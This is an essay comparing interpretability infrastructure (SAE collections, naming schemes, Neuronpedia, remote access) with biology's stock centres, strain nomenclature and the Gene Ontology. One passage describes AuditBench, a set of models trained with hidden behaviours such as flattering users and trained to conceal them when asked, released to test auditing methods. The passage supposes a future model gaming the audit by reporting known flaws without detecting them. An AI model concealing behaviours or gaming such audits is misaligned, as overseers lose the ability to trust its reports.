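A collection of ready-made SAEs can help researchers study a model, as a database helps biologists study a species. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) observed that the cost of training a full set of SAEs was holding back research outside industry, so they released SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for some layers of the 27B version. Students could then study Gemma 2 without training their own SAEs, and many did. The work on absorption described earlier used Gemma 2 2B, as did one of the studies of training data.

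The attraction wore off much faster than it does with a species. Google released Gemma 3 seven months after Gemma Scope, and its interpretability team then built a new collection for the new model. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* said that ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, would replace the 2024 SAEs in its exercises with the new ones. By the end of August 2026, Gemma 4 was out, and Neuronpedia's founder was demonstrating his latest software on Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

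Much worm research is ultimately about humans, and neither species changes much over a few decades, so a worm finding from 1975 is as relevant to humans as it ever was. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, mostly want to understand the most capable AI systems, which keep changing. GPT-2's weights will last as long as somebody keeps a copy, but each new generation of models makes them a less certain guide to the systems people worry about.

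Companies also have more say in which models become common than any fly laboratory had in the choice of organism. Anyone can breed flies, but few groups can afford to train dictionaries for every layer of ten models. Google did so for Gemma 3, its own family of models.

### Old models or new ones

The main reason to keep using an old, small model is that results are easier to check. Gerasimov and colleagues could train 96 SAEs on GPT-2 because each one took little compute, and other researchers can repeat the work for the same reason. A new method's results are also more informative if researchers can compare them with those of several earlier methods on the same network.

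Full documentation is another advantage, though older models don't always have it. With Pythia, a researcher who finds a feature for court citations can count the citations in the training text, then check saved copies of the model to see when the feature appeared. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text. Joseph Bloom trained his SAEs for that model on OpenWebText, a public imitation of it, according to the settings in Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB*. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained theirs on text of the kind Google used for Gemma 3, which outsiders can't obtain. Of the six models in the table, only Pythia has a fully public training history. Olmo 3, a more recent model from the Allen Institute for AI, also comes with its training data and saved copies, so researchers who want documentation no longer have to settle for a weak model.

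The case against old models is that they lack much of the behaviour people want to explain. GPT-2 Small can't hold a conversation or work through a problem in steps. Even the largest Pythia model often produces nonsense in reply to a harmful request, so it isn't much use for studying how models refuse. Google DeepMind said it moved to Gemma 3 partly to study more complex behaviour, and it made a version of every dictionary for the instruction-tuned models, which have extra training to follow requests and chat.

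We also have less reason to expect findings to carry over from GPT-2 to newer models than from flies to humans. Flies and humans inherited many genes from a common ancestor, which is why St. Pierre and colleagues could find human counterparts for most of the fly stem-cell genes they studied. GPT-2 and a 2026 model have a weaker connection, since they share a general design and some of the same kinds of training text. No database lists which features of one correspond to features of the other, and some of the newest models have parts that GPT-2 lacks.

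For these reasons, a new method probably needs two test models, an old one where its results can be compared with others' and a recent one that does something worth explaining. Model families help connect the two. McDougall and colleagues trained their more detailed sets of dictionaries at four fixed depths, 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. These are layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 in the 4B model and layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 in the 27B model. A researcher can look for a pattern in the small model and then check the same relative depth in the large one, much as worm researchers check a finding in a related species.

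### A worm strain, symbol by symbol

Researchers have to name the parts of whatever they study. *Pre-dauer starvation rapidly and reversibly reduces niche proliferative signaling*, a 2026 paper on the worm's germ line, lists among its materials a strain written CB1370 *daf-2(e1370)* III, in which every symbol has a fixed meaning.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CB | Strain code of the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge |
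| 1370 | The strain's number within that laboratory's series |
| *daf* | A class of genes whose mutants enter the dauer stage, a kind of dormancy, abnormally |
| *2* | The second gene of that class that researchers named |
| *e* | The same laboratory's code for mutations |
| *1370* | The mutation's number within the laboratory's series |
| III | The chromosome that carries the gene |

The name *e1370* refers to an allele, which is a particular version of a gene. Typography shows whether a name refers to a gene, a protein or an abnormality. *A Transparent Window into Biology*, a primer on the worm, gives the example of *mec-7*, in italics, for a gene, MEC-7 for the protein that cells make from it, and Mec for its mutants' poor response to touch.

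According to WormBase's *UserGuide:Revised Nomenclature*, the database supervises the naming of worm strains, alleles and genes together with the Caenorhabditis Genetics Center. Every laboratory that does long-term genetic work on the worm gets its own codes, one in capitals for strains and one in lower case for alleles. The codes can't end in letters that look like digits, such as a capital O. A laboratory with a code can number a new mutation without asking anyone, because no other laboratory will use that prefix. But researchers have to apply to WormBase for a new gene name, because several laboratories may be working on the same gene.

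Separate names for strain and allele help researchers work out whether a mutation or something else in the genome causes an effect. SciCrunch's *Resource Summary Report* (2025) describes a strain called DR1563, which has the same allele as CB1370, *daf-2(e1370)*. Geneticists made it by crossing CB1370 with N2 three times, which removes many of the unrelated mutations CB1370 may have picked up. A third strain, GR1336 in the Caenorhabditis Genetics Center's *Strain Information*, has the same allele plus an added working copy of the gene. Suppose one laboratory sees an effect in CB1370 that another can't find in DR1563. Both can see from the allele name that they studied the same mutation, so they should suspect a difference elsewhere in the genome. The Loer lab's *C. elegans Genetic Nomenclature Basics* therefore advises people to label their worms with the strain number, which also identifies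 the background.

Allele names also stay the same when researchers correct a mistake about a gene. Researchers named one gene *sup-2*, for "suppressor", because a mutation in it, *e997*, suppressed the effects of a mutation in another gene. *sup-2* later turned out to be *erd-2.1*. The strain list in *Allele-specific suppression in Caenorhabditis elegans reveals details of EMS mutagenesis* includes both *sup-2(e997)* and *erd-2.1(e997)*, and anyone who searches it for *e997* will find both.

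Because readable names change, the databases also give each gene an arbitrary identifier. In WormBase, the identifier for *daf-2* is WBGene00000898. FlyBase identifiers consist of the letters FBgn and seven digits, and users can search by them as well as by names and symbols (Gramates, Agapite and colleagues, *FlyBase*, 2022).

These numbers are most useful when curators merge or split records. After a merge, the combined record lists the old numbers as secondary identifiers, so they still lead to the right page. A split is harder to handle because the old number now leads to two genes, and software can't determine from the number alone which of them an old experiment was about. Someone has to check where the mutation lies or which piece of DNA the researchers used. FlyBase's ID Validator checks lists of old identifiers against the current records, but a person still has to resolve the ambiguous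 ones.

### One transcoder, two addresses

Neuronpedia's naming scheme is a little like the worm's. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* gives the format as model, layer, description and author, as in GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB. RES is short for the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer reads from and adds to. JB is Joseph Bloom. His initials serve as a laboratory code, but no one registers initials, so another researcher could publish sparse autoencoders under the same ones.

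Larger projects have moved away from the format. One of Google's transcoders for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B has the Neuronpedia address gemma-3-4b-it/26-gemmascope-2-transcoder-262k, which has a project name in place of the description and no author. Google's own copy is on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish model files. It is in Google's repository for that model, inside a folder for transcoders of every layer, and its path ends in "layer_26_width_262k_l0_small_affine". Neuronpedia's *26-GEMMASCOPE-2-TRANSCODER-262K* also gives this path.

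The end of the longer path identifies which transcoder is meant. L0 is the average number of features active on a token, and "small" means that Google aimed for a low L0. "Affine" means that the transcoder has an extra direct connection from its input to its output, which handles the simplest part of the layer's computation. McDougall and colleagues list eight transcoders for this layer, covering two widths and two L0 targets, each with and without the extra connection. The short address would fit any of the four with 262k features, so a citation of only "26-gemmascope-2-transcoder-262k, feature 500" is unambiguous only if Neuronpedia has uploaded just one of them.

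The page gives readers little help. In 2026 its section on how to load the transcoder read "No Configuration Found", and Neuronpedia's *24-GEMMASCOPE-2-TRANSCODER-262K*, the page for a transcoder two layers earlier, had the same gap. But Neuronpedia's *4-GEMMASCOPE-ATT-16K*, the page for an SAE from the older Gemma 2 collection, gives the number of features, the number format, the exact place in the layer, the SAE's design and a dataset.

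The Hugging Face page for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* also has mistakes. It covers the 4B model but at one point describes the SAEs as belonging to the 270M model. Its sample code tries to load layer 12 from a folder that, according to McDougall and colleagues' list, contains only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. Layer 12 is on the list for the 270M model, so somebody probably copied the text from that model's page. The page also gives widths of "64k" and "256k" where the announcement has "65k" and "262k". These are the same sizes, since 256 × 1,024 is 262,144, but a search for one label won't find the other. The highest L0 setting is "large" (60 to 150) on the page and "big" (90 to 150) in the announcement.

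Google's earlier collection put the measured value in the name, as in "average_l0_88", which was clumsier but exact. However, its page for Gemma 2 2B, *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, has a warning about "small labelling issues" and some SAEs that appear twice. FlyBase's curators would merge such duplicates and keep both ID numbers, but users of Google's collection have to notice for themselves that two addresses lead to the same SAE.

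### The SAELens registry and interp-engine

The nearest thing to a central register is a file in SAELens, an open-source library for training and loading SAEs. Users give two names, a release and an SAE within it, such as "gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical" and "layer_12/width_16k/canonical". The library uses them to find the file on Hugging Face and load it. "Canonical" here means the default among several SAEs with different L0s, not the unique and complete units that Leask and colleagues were looking for. Researchers who use another library can contribute a small converter, so the register can cover SAEs in many formats.

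Volunteers and researchers correct the entries in SAELens as they find errors. SAELens' *Releases* (2025) lists an October 2025 release that fixed the layer number of some Llama SAEs and the name of a measuring point, and changed "google/gemma-2-2b" to "gemma-2-2b". An older change log, which Safety CLI hosts, includes a correction to the width of one set of Llama SAEs. But the names have no version number, so people who loaded an entry before and after a correction may cite the same name for different settings.

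Instructions also go out of date. The camera-lens feature comes from Bloom's SAEs for Gemma-2B. On their Hugging Face page, *Gemma 2b Residual Stream SAEs*, Bloom marks the loading code as obsolete and sends readers to the SAELens tutorials. He also stored the training settings and the library's version number with the weights, so a determined user can still work out how to load them.

Even with a register of dictionaries, researchers need agreed names for the places where the dictionaries attach. "Residual stream, layer 2" is ambiguous, because the stream has one value entering a layer and another leaving it. Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs use the value entering the layer, while the Llama SAEs on Neuronpedia use the value leaving it, so a researcher who compares "layer 2" in both is comparing places one layer apart. The loading code from EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia, uses a third style of name,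 such as "layers.10".

Software can hide these differences if it uses one set of names for every model. Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, announced such a program, interp-engine, on 31 August 2026. Its 34 standard measuring points, which he calls hook points, apply to models from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, including recent designs with several residual streams instead of one. A diagram shows where each point is and how the model computes the value there. Lin built interp-engine to run Neuronpedia, and on DeepSeek V4 Flash he reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's standard library. His names may spread more because the program is fast than because they are good, since researchers will want the speed anyway.

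Lin also compared the program's outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models. He found several cases where another tool gave wrong outputs, and helped fix them. He doesn't name the tools or say how large the errors were, so readers can't tell from the announcement whether any published result depends on them. A common name for a measuring point makes this kind of check possible, because two programs meant to read the same point should return the same numbers. Lin has published the scripts, so others can repeat the comparison.

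### What a lasting identifier needs

To find a feature again, a stranger needs five pieces of information. For a feature of the layer-26 transcoder they would be as follows.

| Field | Entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned, and the exact weights file | The user runs the transcoder on the wrong version of the model |
| Measuring point | Reads the input to the MLP of layer 26, counting from 0, and predicts the MLP's output | The user takes activations from a neighbouring layer or the wrong place in this one |
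| Dictionary version | Gemma Scope 2, 262,144 features, small L0, with the direct connection, and the exact file | The user loads one of the other three transcoders, where the same number may mean something else |
| Index | A number from 0 to 262,143 | Only the label is left, and several features may share it |
| Normalisation | No extra scaling, because Google built it into the weights | The feature is active far too often, or never |

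(The MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.)

The worst omissions are those that produce no error message. Gemma-2B and Gemma 2 2B are different models with similar names, but one represents a token as 2,048 numbers and the other as 2,304, so an SAE for one won't run on the other and the user finds out immediately. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B use the same number of values per token, so an SAE for one will run on the other and produce plausible features, but their strengths will be somewhat wrong.

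Normalisation errors can be silent too. Activations may be hundreds of times larger in one layer than in another, so designers often divide them by a fixed number before training. Suppose they divide by 50. Suppose also that for one feature, the encoder's weights turn the raw activations into a score of 200 on the word "lens" and 10 on the word "the", and that the learned offset is −3. The correct strengths are

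$$\mathrm{ReLU}(200/50-3)=1 \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(10/50-3)=0$$

so the feature is active on "lens" only. A user who forgets to divide gets 197 and 7, and concludes that the feature responds to both words. One who divides twice gets zero for both and may report the feature as dead. McDougall and colleagues avoid the problem by adjusting the weights after training so that users can supply raw activations. SAELens instead offers several options, which SAELens' *Training SAEs* lists under a setting called normalize_activations, so a user needs to know which one the designer chose.

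A good identifier would also record descent. McDougall and colleagues made the dictionaries for the instruction-tuned models by training the finished base-model dictionaries a little further on chats. Feature 500 in the new dictionary therefore began as feature 500 in the old one, and probably often still means much the same thing. The two features are related more like DR1563 and CB1370 than like two independent discoveries, and a user would want to know this before treating the second as confirmation of the first.

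All five fields are too much to type into a sentence. Worm researchers use a short, readable name instead of writing out a genome, and the database keeps the details under a number that never changes. Neuronpedia and Google put the details in the name, so when a width or layer turns out to be wrong, they must either keep a false name or break every link to it. A meaningless number would avoid that. The files themselves could be identified by a checksum, a short code that software computes from a file's contents. This wouldn't require a committee, since anyone with the file can compute the code, and any change to the weights changes it. But a checksum doesn't record whether two files are related or whether one replaced the other, so somebody would still have to keep a register.

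## Distributing materials: stock centres and released weights

Once readers know which strain or dictionary a paper used, they still have to obtain it. Fly and worm researchers order living animals from a stock centre, usually for less than $30 each, while interpretability researchers download files for almost nothing. But stock centres also check, maintain and document what they hold, and download sites do much less of this.

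### From deposit to delivery

The Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center, at Indiana University, has the largest public collection of flies. The Caenorhabditis Genetics Center has supplied worms since 1978, first from the University of Missouri and since 1992 from the University of Minnesota, according to WormBase's *Strains*.

Stock centres usually acquire a strain because the researcher who made it offers it. *Taking Stock of the Drosophila Research Ecosystem* (Bilder and Irvine, 2017) reports that 98 donors gave Bloomington 2,600 stocks in 2016. Bloomington particularly wants well-documented mutations that knock out genes its collection doesn't yet cover. According to *Caenorhabditis Genetics Center*, a grant summary from the US National Institutes of Health, the worm centre aims to hold a knockout mutation for every gene, and its staff make some strains themselves.

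New material then needs checking. Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied the American Type Culture Collection, a public collection of cells and microbes. Collections of this kind test whether a sample is alive and is what the depositor says it is, and they repeat the tests from time to time. In the 1970s, Walter Nelson-Rees and his collaborators found that HeLa, a vigorous line of human cancer cells, had contaminated dozens of widely used cell lines, so some laboratories had spent years studying the wrong cells. A single laboratory has little reason to pay for thorough tests, but a collection can spread the cost over everyone who orders the sample. The checks can be slow, and some cell lines took two years to become officially available.

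Upkeep depends on the species. Worms survive freezing, and the worm centre keeps its core collection in liquid nitrogen, according to an older grant abstract on Grantome. Nobody has a dependable way to freeze flies, so Bloomington's staff have to keep every stock alive and breeding on fresh food. Bilder and Irvine point out that flies kept this way accumulate new mutations, and that a disaster could wipe out strains permanently.

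Centres also keep material that few people want at the time. In the late 1960s biologists found the bacterium *Thermus aquaticus* in a Yellowstone hot spring and deposited it in the American Type Culture Collection, with no practical use in mind. More than 15 years later, Kary Mullis used it to develop the polymerase chain reaction, now a standard way to copy DNA.

Each strain also has a catalogue entry. The worm centre's searchable strain list links to WormBase, where customers can read about a strain's genes before ordering. Bloomington takes orders through its website and ships flies every week. Customers can't choose how many plates of a strain the worm centre sends, but they can breed more worms themselves.

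| | Bloomington (flies) | Caenorhabditis Genetics Center (worms) |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings | 59,000 stocks in 2016 | 23,000 strains |
| Sent out each year | 217,000 samples in 2016 | About 30,000 strains |
| Storage | Living cultures | Liquid nitrogen for the core collection |
| Price of each strain | $28.80 for the first five in a year, $17.80 for the next 95, then $9.20 (2025) | $10, or $150 for companies (2026) |

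An academic laboratory ordering ten strains would pay $233 for flies or $100 for worms, plus charges for handling, postage or international orders. Remaking even one strain would nearly always cost more. The fly prices come from the Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center, the worm prices from the Caenorhabditis Genetics Center's *CGC FAQ* (2026), and the other worm figures from NIH.

### Whether a public collection speeds up research

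Researchers tend to deposit their most useful material, so papers about deposited material would probably attract more citations even if depositing it had no effect. Furman and Stern avoided this problem by studying three sets of cancer-research materials that moved to the American Type Culture Collection for reasons unrelated to their usefulness. Two came from the Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering in the early 1980s, when those institutions were short of funds. The third began moving in 1994, after Adi Gazdar, the scientist in charge of it, changed jobs.

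Furman and Stern identified 108 papers that first described these materials, matched each with a similar paper from the same journal and year, and counted citations to both up to 2001. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other. As an invented example, suppose a paper had 10 citations a year before its cells moved and 8 a year afterwards, while its match fell from 5 to 2. If the first paper had declined at the same rate as its match, it would have fallen to 4, so the move appears to have doubled its citations.

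The estimated gain ranged from 57% to 135%, depending on the statistical model. Furman and Stern estimated 125% when they allowed for fixed differences between papers, and 68% when they also let the deposited papers follow a separate trend as they aged. The gain grew from about 40% soon after the transfer to more than 125% ten years later. The number of institutions citing a paper for the first time rose by 98%.

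They also roughly estimated the cost. Even if adding an item to the collection cost $10,000, the top of the range in one survey, each extra citation would cost about a third as much as one obtained by funding new research. For papers like those in the study, it would cost less than a tenth as much.

These are large effects from a small and unusual sample. All but six of the 108 papers concern materials that moved in the early 1980s, and all the materials went to one collection. Researchers could already get the materials informally, so the study compares a public collection with informal sharing. A collection might help more where there was no sharing before. Citations may also have risen partly because the catalogue listed the papers, which might have drawn citations away from other papers by the same researchers. But Furman and Stern found that closely related papers gained citations too.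 That makes simple switching unlikely, though extra attention to the researchers could have raised citations to both groups of papers.

The study can't fully separate the value of testing from the value of easier access. Science 2.0's *Research Goes Viral* reports that citations rose by 70% for papers in leading journals and 116% for papers in lesser-known journals. Testing could explain the difference, since readers have more reason to doubt results in a lesser-known journal, but the statistical evidence for a difference is weak.

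### Mice behind patents

A second study looked at legal restrictions. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering mice. One produces the Oncomouse by adding a gene that makes the animal prone to cancer. The other, Cre-lox, lets researchers switch off a gene in a chosen tissue. Few universities signed DuPont's licence, which required annual reports on experiments, limited the exchange of mice between laboratories, and claimed a share of income from any resulting commercial product.

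The National Institutes of Health then negotiated two agreements with DuPont, for Cre-lox mice in 1998 and Oncomice in 1999. These let academic researchers get the mice under a simple licence from the Jackson Laboratory, a large non-profit supplier in Maine. The agreements didn't affect mice with natural mutations or mice made with the more common knockout method, whose patent the University of Utah had never enforced.

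Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, used this difference as a natural experiment. Their sample had 2,171 papers that each described a new mouse, including 28 on Cre-lox mice and 102 on Oncomice. In a 2009 draft, they estimated that the agreements raised annual citations to those 130 papers by 30% relative to the others. The increase was 22% in the first three years after a two-year adjustment period, and 43% later.

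Most of the increase came from senior authors who had never cited a given mouse before. Their citations rose by 38%, compared with a statistically insignificant 13% for those who had. The citing papers also covered new subjects. Aghion (2016) reports in *Économie de la science* that keywords that had not appeared in earlier citations of the same mouse rose by 26%, with no significant change in familiar ones.

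The size of the immediate effect is less certain. When the researchers let the two groups of papers follow different trends, the initial jump fell to about 15%, with weak statistical support, and was followed by growth of about 5% a year. The agreements made Cre-lox mice both legally safe to use and available from a central supplier. The Jackson Laboratory had already been distributing Oncomice in defiance of DuPont, so for Oncomice the change was mainly legal. Citations rose by 47% for Cre-lox papers and 27% for Oncomouse papers, which suggests that both kinds of access mattered, but the sample of 28 Cre-lox papers is too small to confirm this.

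Murray and colleagues found no decline in the creation of new mice after access became cheaper. A decline was possible because patents are supposed to reward people for making new tools. Their result applies to university scientists, who are also motivated by careers and grants, so it doesn't establish that a company would have developed Cre-lox without the prospect of a patent.

### Why worm researchers shared more

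Mouse researchers were slow to share even without DuPont. *Use and Misuse of Material Transfer Agreements* (Bubela, Guebert and Mishra, 2015) cites an estimate that only about 35% of mouse strains were available to other researchers. *A response to Rome* (Voell, Farris and colleagues, 2010) reports a survey of 680 worm researchers, of whom 60% had deposited strains in the Caenorhabditis Genetics Center and 94% had received strains from it. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the mouse estimate counts strains rather than people. The worm survey also recruited mainly through WormBase, whose registered users may be more willing to share than most. But the apparent difference in sharing fits other evidence about the two fields.

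One reason is that mice are useful for developing drugs, so universities and companies may hope to profit from a new strain. Voell and colleagues found very little patenting of the worm itself, perhaps because results from worms rarely lead straight to a product. *The mouse that trolled* describes how companies used patents to control access to some mice bred to develop Alzheimer's-like disease. They wanted to protect their own drug programmes, none of which produced a treatment.

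Mice also cost more to make and distribute. In the 1990s creating a new line took at least 18 months, and some scientists who had made a Cre-lox mouse expected co-authorship on papers that used it. Bubela and colleagues add that researchers feared rivals would use the mice they received to make a discovery first. Laboratories also needed staff time to answer requests for popular strains.

Contracts caused further delay. A material transfer agreement sets the terms on which one institution sends research material to another. University lawyers often negotiated these agreements one by one, although Bubela and colleagues found only 24 legal disputes involving one. By contrast, about 80% of the worm researchers said they mostly distributed materials without such formalities. Voell and colleagues also credit Sydney Brenner and John Sulston, two leaders of early worm research, with establishing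 the habit of sharing.

The Jackson Laboratory made mouse sharing easier by standardising the terms of deposit. It sends most strains to academic researchers with only a notice that they are for research and not for resale or transfer. If a depositor sets separate terms for companies, a company must sign an agreement with the depositor before the laboratory sends it the mice. Addgene, a non-profit distributor of small DNA molecules called plasmids, doesn't let anyone edit its contract and won't send a plasmid to a university whose lawyers insist on different wording.

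### What interpretability researchers release

Collections of SAEs are the closest equivalent to a stock centre's catalogue. Besides Google's two Gemma Scope collections, researchers often use Llama Scope, which He, Shu and colleagues released in 2024. It has SAEs of two sizes for four places in each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In January 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire released an SAE for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and another for one layer of Llama 3.3 70B.

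| Collection | Dictionary weights | Training code | Text used for training | Stored activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Public | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Public | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Llama Scope | Public | Public | Public dataset | Not released |
| Goodfire's SAEs | Public | Not released | Public dataset of chats | Not released |

Weights are enough to inspect a feature or use it to change the model's behaviour. To find out whether the feature would reappear in a second training run, researchers also need the training code and similar text. They can run this test for Llama Scope. For Google's collections, they would have to write the code themselves and substitute other text, so if a feature were missing, they couldn't be sure whether the random seed or the substitutions had caused it.

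Withholding the activations matters less, because researchers can recompute them and few could store the originals. In its 2024 announcement of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind reported saving about 20 pebibytes of activations during training, which is more than 4,000 times the size of Neuronpedia's public data.

Licences set the terms for using released weights, as material transfer agreements do for biological materials. Google released the Gemma Scope dictionaries under a Creative Commons licence that allows almost any use with attribution. But a dictionary has to be used with its model, and Gemma 2 has separate terms that forbid certain uses. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 also restricts some uses, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask for permission. These terms rarely hinder academic work, but a researcher comparing five models may have to read several sets of them.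 Pythia and Qwen3 are simpler, because both use the standard Apache 2.0 licence.

Researchers also share models with planted flaws. *AuditBench* (2026) is a public collection of 56 such models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country, and was trained not to reveal it when asked. The release also includes an automated investigator and the code for scoring it. Other groups can therefore test a new method on the same flawed models, as geneticists test a new technique on a known mutant.

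A mutant fly is still useful once its mutation is known, but a test model may not be. AuditBench's list of behaviours is public, so a future language model could be trained on it and then report those flaws without having detected them. Collections of this kind will probably need new models regularly, or some that their makers keep secret until testing is over.

AuditBench also provides some evidence on how much access investigators need. Its automated investigator did best with tools that only exchanged text with the model, although tools that examined the model's internals sometimes helped. This weakens the case for releasing weights just to find hidden behaviour, though researchers still need the weights to explain how the behaviour works.

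### What stays scarce when copying is free

A stock centre has to limit its collection because every strain needs space and care, but a website can store thousands of dictionaries and send out a million copies. Interpretability researchers have more trouble getting computers large enough to run the models, software that loads the files correctly, and access to the most capable models.

Large models need expensive hardware. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, while many of the processors used for AI have 80 gigabytes of memory. A laboratory therefore needs at least two of them to use Goodfire's larger SAE. Llama 3.1 405B would need at least eleven. Researchers can compress a model to fit on fewer processors, but compression changes its activations slightly, so an SAE trained on the original model may give different results on the compressed one.

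Loading code causes fewer problems at first, but they tend to get worse with time because the software around the weights file changes while the file stays the same. This happened with Bloom's instructions for the SAE that contains the camera-lens feature. Hugging Face doesn't require anyone to check that an upload still works.

The regular tests at public collections suggest a simple remedy. The maker of a dictionary could publish a short sentence and the strengths of the features active on each word. Every few months, a program could load the dictionary, run the sentence and compare the numbers. This would catch missing files, many cases where the wrong layer is used, and normalisation errors that otherwise give no warning. It wouldn't show that the features mean anything, just as a contamination test doesn't show that a cell line is a good model of a disease.

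### Remote access to large models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a US government-funded service, led from Northeastern University, that runs large open models for researchers who don't have the hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues describe it in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024). NNsight is the free software that researchers use to write their experiments.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one direction in layer 60 of Llama 3.1 405B affects the model's next word. She writes a short program that specifies the prompt and the layer, removes the direction from the activations, and requests the probabilities of the next word. NNsight sends the program to the service, which already has the model in memory. The server runs the prompt through the model up to layer 60, removes the direction, finishes the calculation and returns the probabilities. Other researchers can use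 the same copy of the model for different experiments, because the change affects only her run.

Running the experiment on the server also avoids moving a great deal of data. This model has 126 layers, each of which represents a token as 16,384 numbers. At two bytes per number, the activations between layers for a 1,000-token document take up about 4 gigabytes. The researcher in the example needs only a list of probabilities, which is far smaller. She can also try her program on a small model on her own computer, then send nearly the same code to the service.

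Bilder and Irvine describe a similar arrangement among fly researchers, whose screening centres in Boston and Heidelberg distribute collections of molecules for switching off genes and host visitors who need their high-speed equipment. In both cases researchers share a facility because few laboratories could afford their own.

The service's operators decide which models to keep in memory, and an experiment may have to wait if a model is busy or unavailable. The service also depends on continued funding. Its most important limit is that it can host only models whose owners have released the weights, so it doesn't help with the most capable closed models.

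### Results that outsiders can't repeat

Some of the best-known interpretability results come from closed models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. Both companies let the public browse examples of features. OpenAI also released its training code and SAEs for GPT-2, but neither company released its large model or the SAEs trained on it.

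These results are like those in a paper on a mouse that the laboratory won't send to anyone. Readers can study the published evidence, but they can't look for inputs on which a feature fails or repeat an experiment with different settings. The model's owner also chooses which examples to publish. The results therefore deserve less confidence than similar ones that several independent groups have checked, though they may still be correct, and in some cases a company may be the only group able to obtain them.

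Outsiders can still test the methods on other models. In 2025, two months after publishing attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic released software for making such graphs for open models, including Gemma 2 2B. If other researchers find similar circuits in Gemma, that is evidence that the method works and the circuits may be common, but it doesn't establish whether the published account of Haiku is correct.

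A closed model is in some ways harder to replace than an unshared mouse. A well-funded laboratory could often make the same mutation again, even if it took 18 months. Nobody can rebuild Claude 3 Sonnet from a paper, because they would need its training text, its code and an enormous amount of computing power. Anthropic withdrew the model in July 2025, so outsiders can no longer check how it answers a prompt. A company can also keep a model secret indefinitely, whereas DuPont's patents, despite the trouble they caused, contained public descriptions of the methods and had an expiry date.

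Companies also have a safety reason to withhold weights, which doesn't apply to sharing most mice. Someone who downloads a powerful model can remove its safeguards, and the company can't take the files back. Full release is therefore a lot to ask just so that others can repeat an interpretability experiment.

Remote access could be a compromise. A company could run approved experiments on its own servers, much as the National Deep Inference Fabric does for open models, and return the results without releasing the weights. It would have to limit how much data left the server, since large numbers of activations might help a competitor imitate the model. It would also need to keep old models available long enough for others to check published results. If each company negotiated separately with every university, researchers could face the same delays as mouse geneticists did, so it would be worth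 writing a standard agreement before the service opened.

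## Describing features in a shared vocabulary

A researcher who has downloaded a dictionary still has to find the features she wants, and one of Google's larger transcoders has 262,144 features. She will probably search the labels, which have no agreed wording. Biologists had a similar problem with genes, which the Gene Ontology addresses with a shared vocabulary. Software can follow the relations between its terms to infer what an annotation implies.

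### Inside the Gene Ontology

Ashburner, Ball and colleagues (2000), in *Gene Ontology*, found the word "function" too vague for the vocabulary, because biologists used it for a protein's chemistry, its purpose and its place in the cell. The function of the protein tubulin, for example, could be "GTPase", a reaction it carries out, or "constituent of the mitotic spindle", a structure it helps to form. They therefore divided the vocabulary into three branches, and curators choose terms from each independently.

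| Branch | What its terms describe | Example | Terms in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular function | An activity that a gene's product performs | Protein kinase activity | 10,155 |
| Cellular component | Where in the cell the product is, or which complex it belongs to | Mitochondrion | 4,052 |
| Biological process | The larger job that the activity contributes to | DNA repair | 25,699 |

In April 2000, the Gene Ontology's three branches had about 4,500 terms in total, according to *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025).

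A term can have several parents (the broader terms directly above it). Ashburner and colleagues placed DNA ligation, the joining of DNA strands, under replication, repair and recombination, because yeast cells do it in all three. In a strict tree, they would have had to pick one. Terms are also linked in different ways, and Gene Ontology's documentation specifies which types of link let an annotation also apply to the broader term.

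| Relation | Example | Does an annotation pass up? |
|---|---|---|
| is a | Protein kinase activity is a kinase activity | Yes |
| part of | The inner mitochondrial membrane is part of the mitochondrion | Yes |
| has part | Receptor tyrosine kinase activity has part ATP hydrolysis activity | No |
| regulates | One process regulates glycolysis, the breakdown of sugar | No, because a gene that controls glycolysis may not take part in it |

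A curator who enters "protein kinase activity" doesn't have to enter "kinase activity" as well, because the specific term implies the general one. Gene Ontology's *Transitivity in GO* explains that negative annotations carry over from general to specific, so a protein without kinase activity can't have protein kinase activity either. If a protein has no annotation for an activity, it may still have that activity, but nobody has recorded whether it does.

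Because software follows these links automatically, one wrong link can create many false annotations. *How the gene ontology evolves* (Leonelli, Diehl and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from spliceosomes, the machines that cut unneeded stretches out of RNA. Most organisms whose cells have a nucleus use two kinds, major and minor, and both contain a component called U5. Curators had entered U5 as part of each kind. The links therefore assigned yeast's U5 genes to the minor spliceosome, which yeast doesn't have. The curators fixed this with "has part", which points from the whole to the component.

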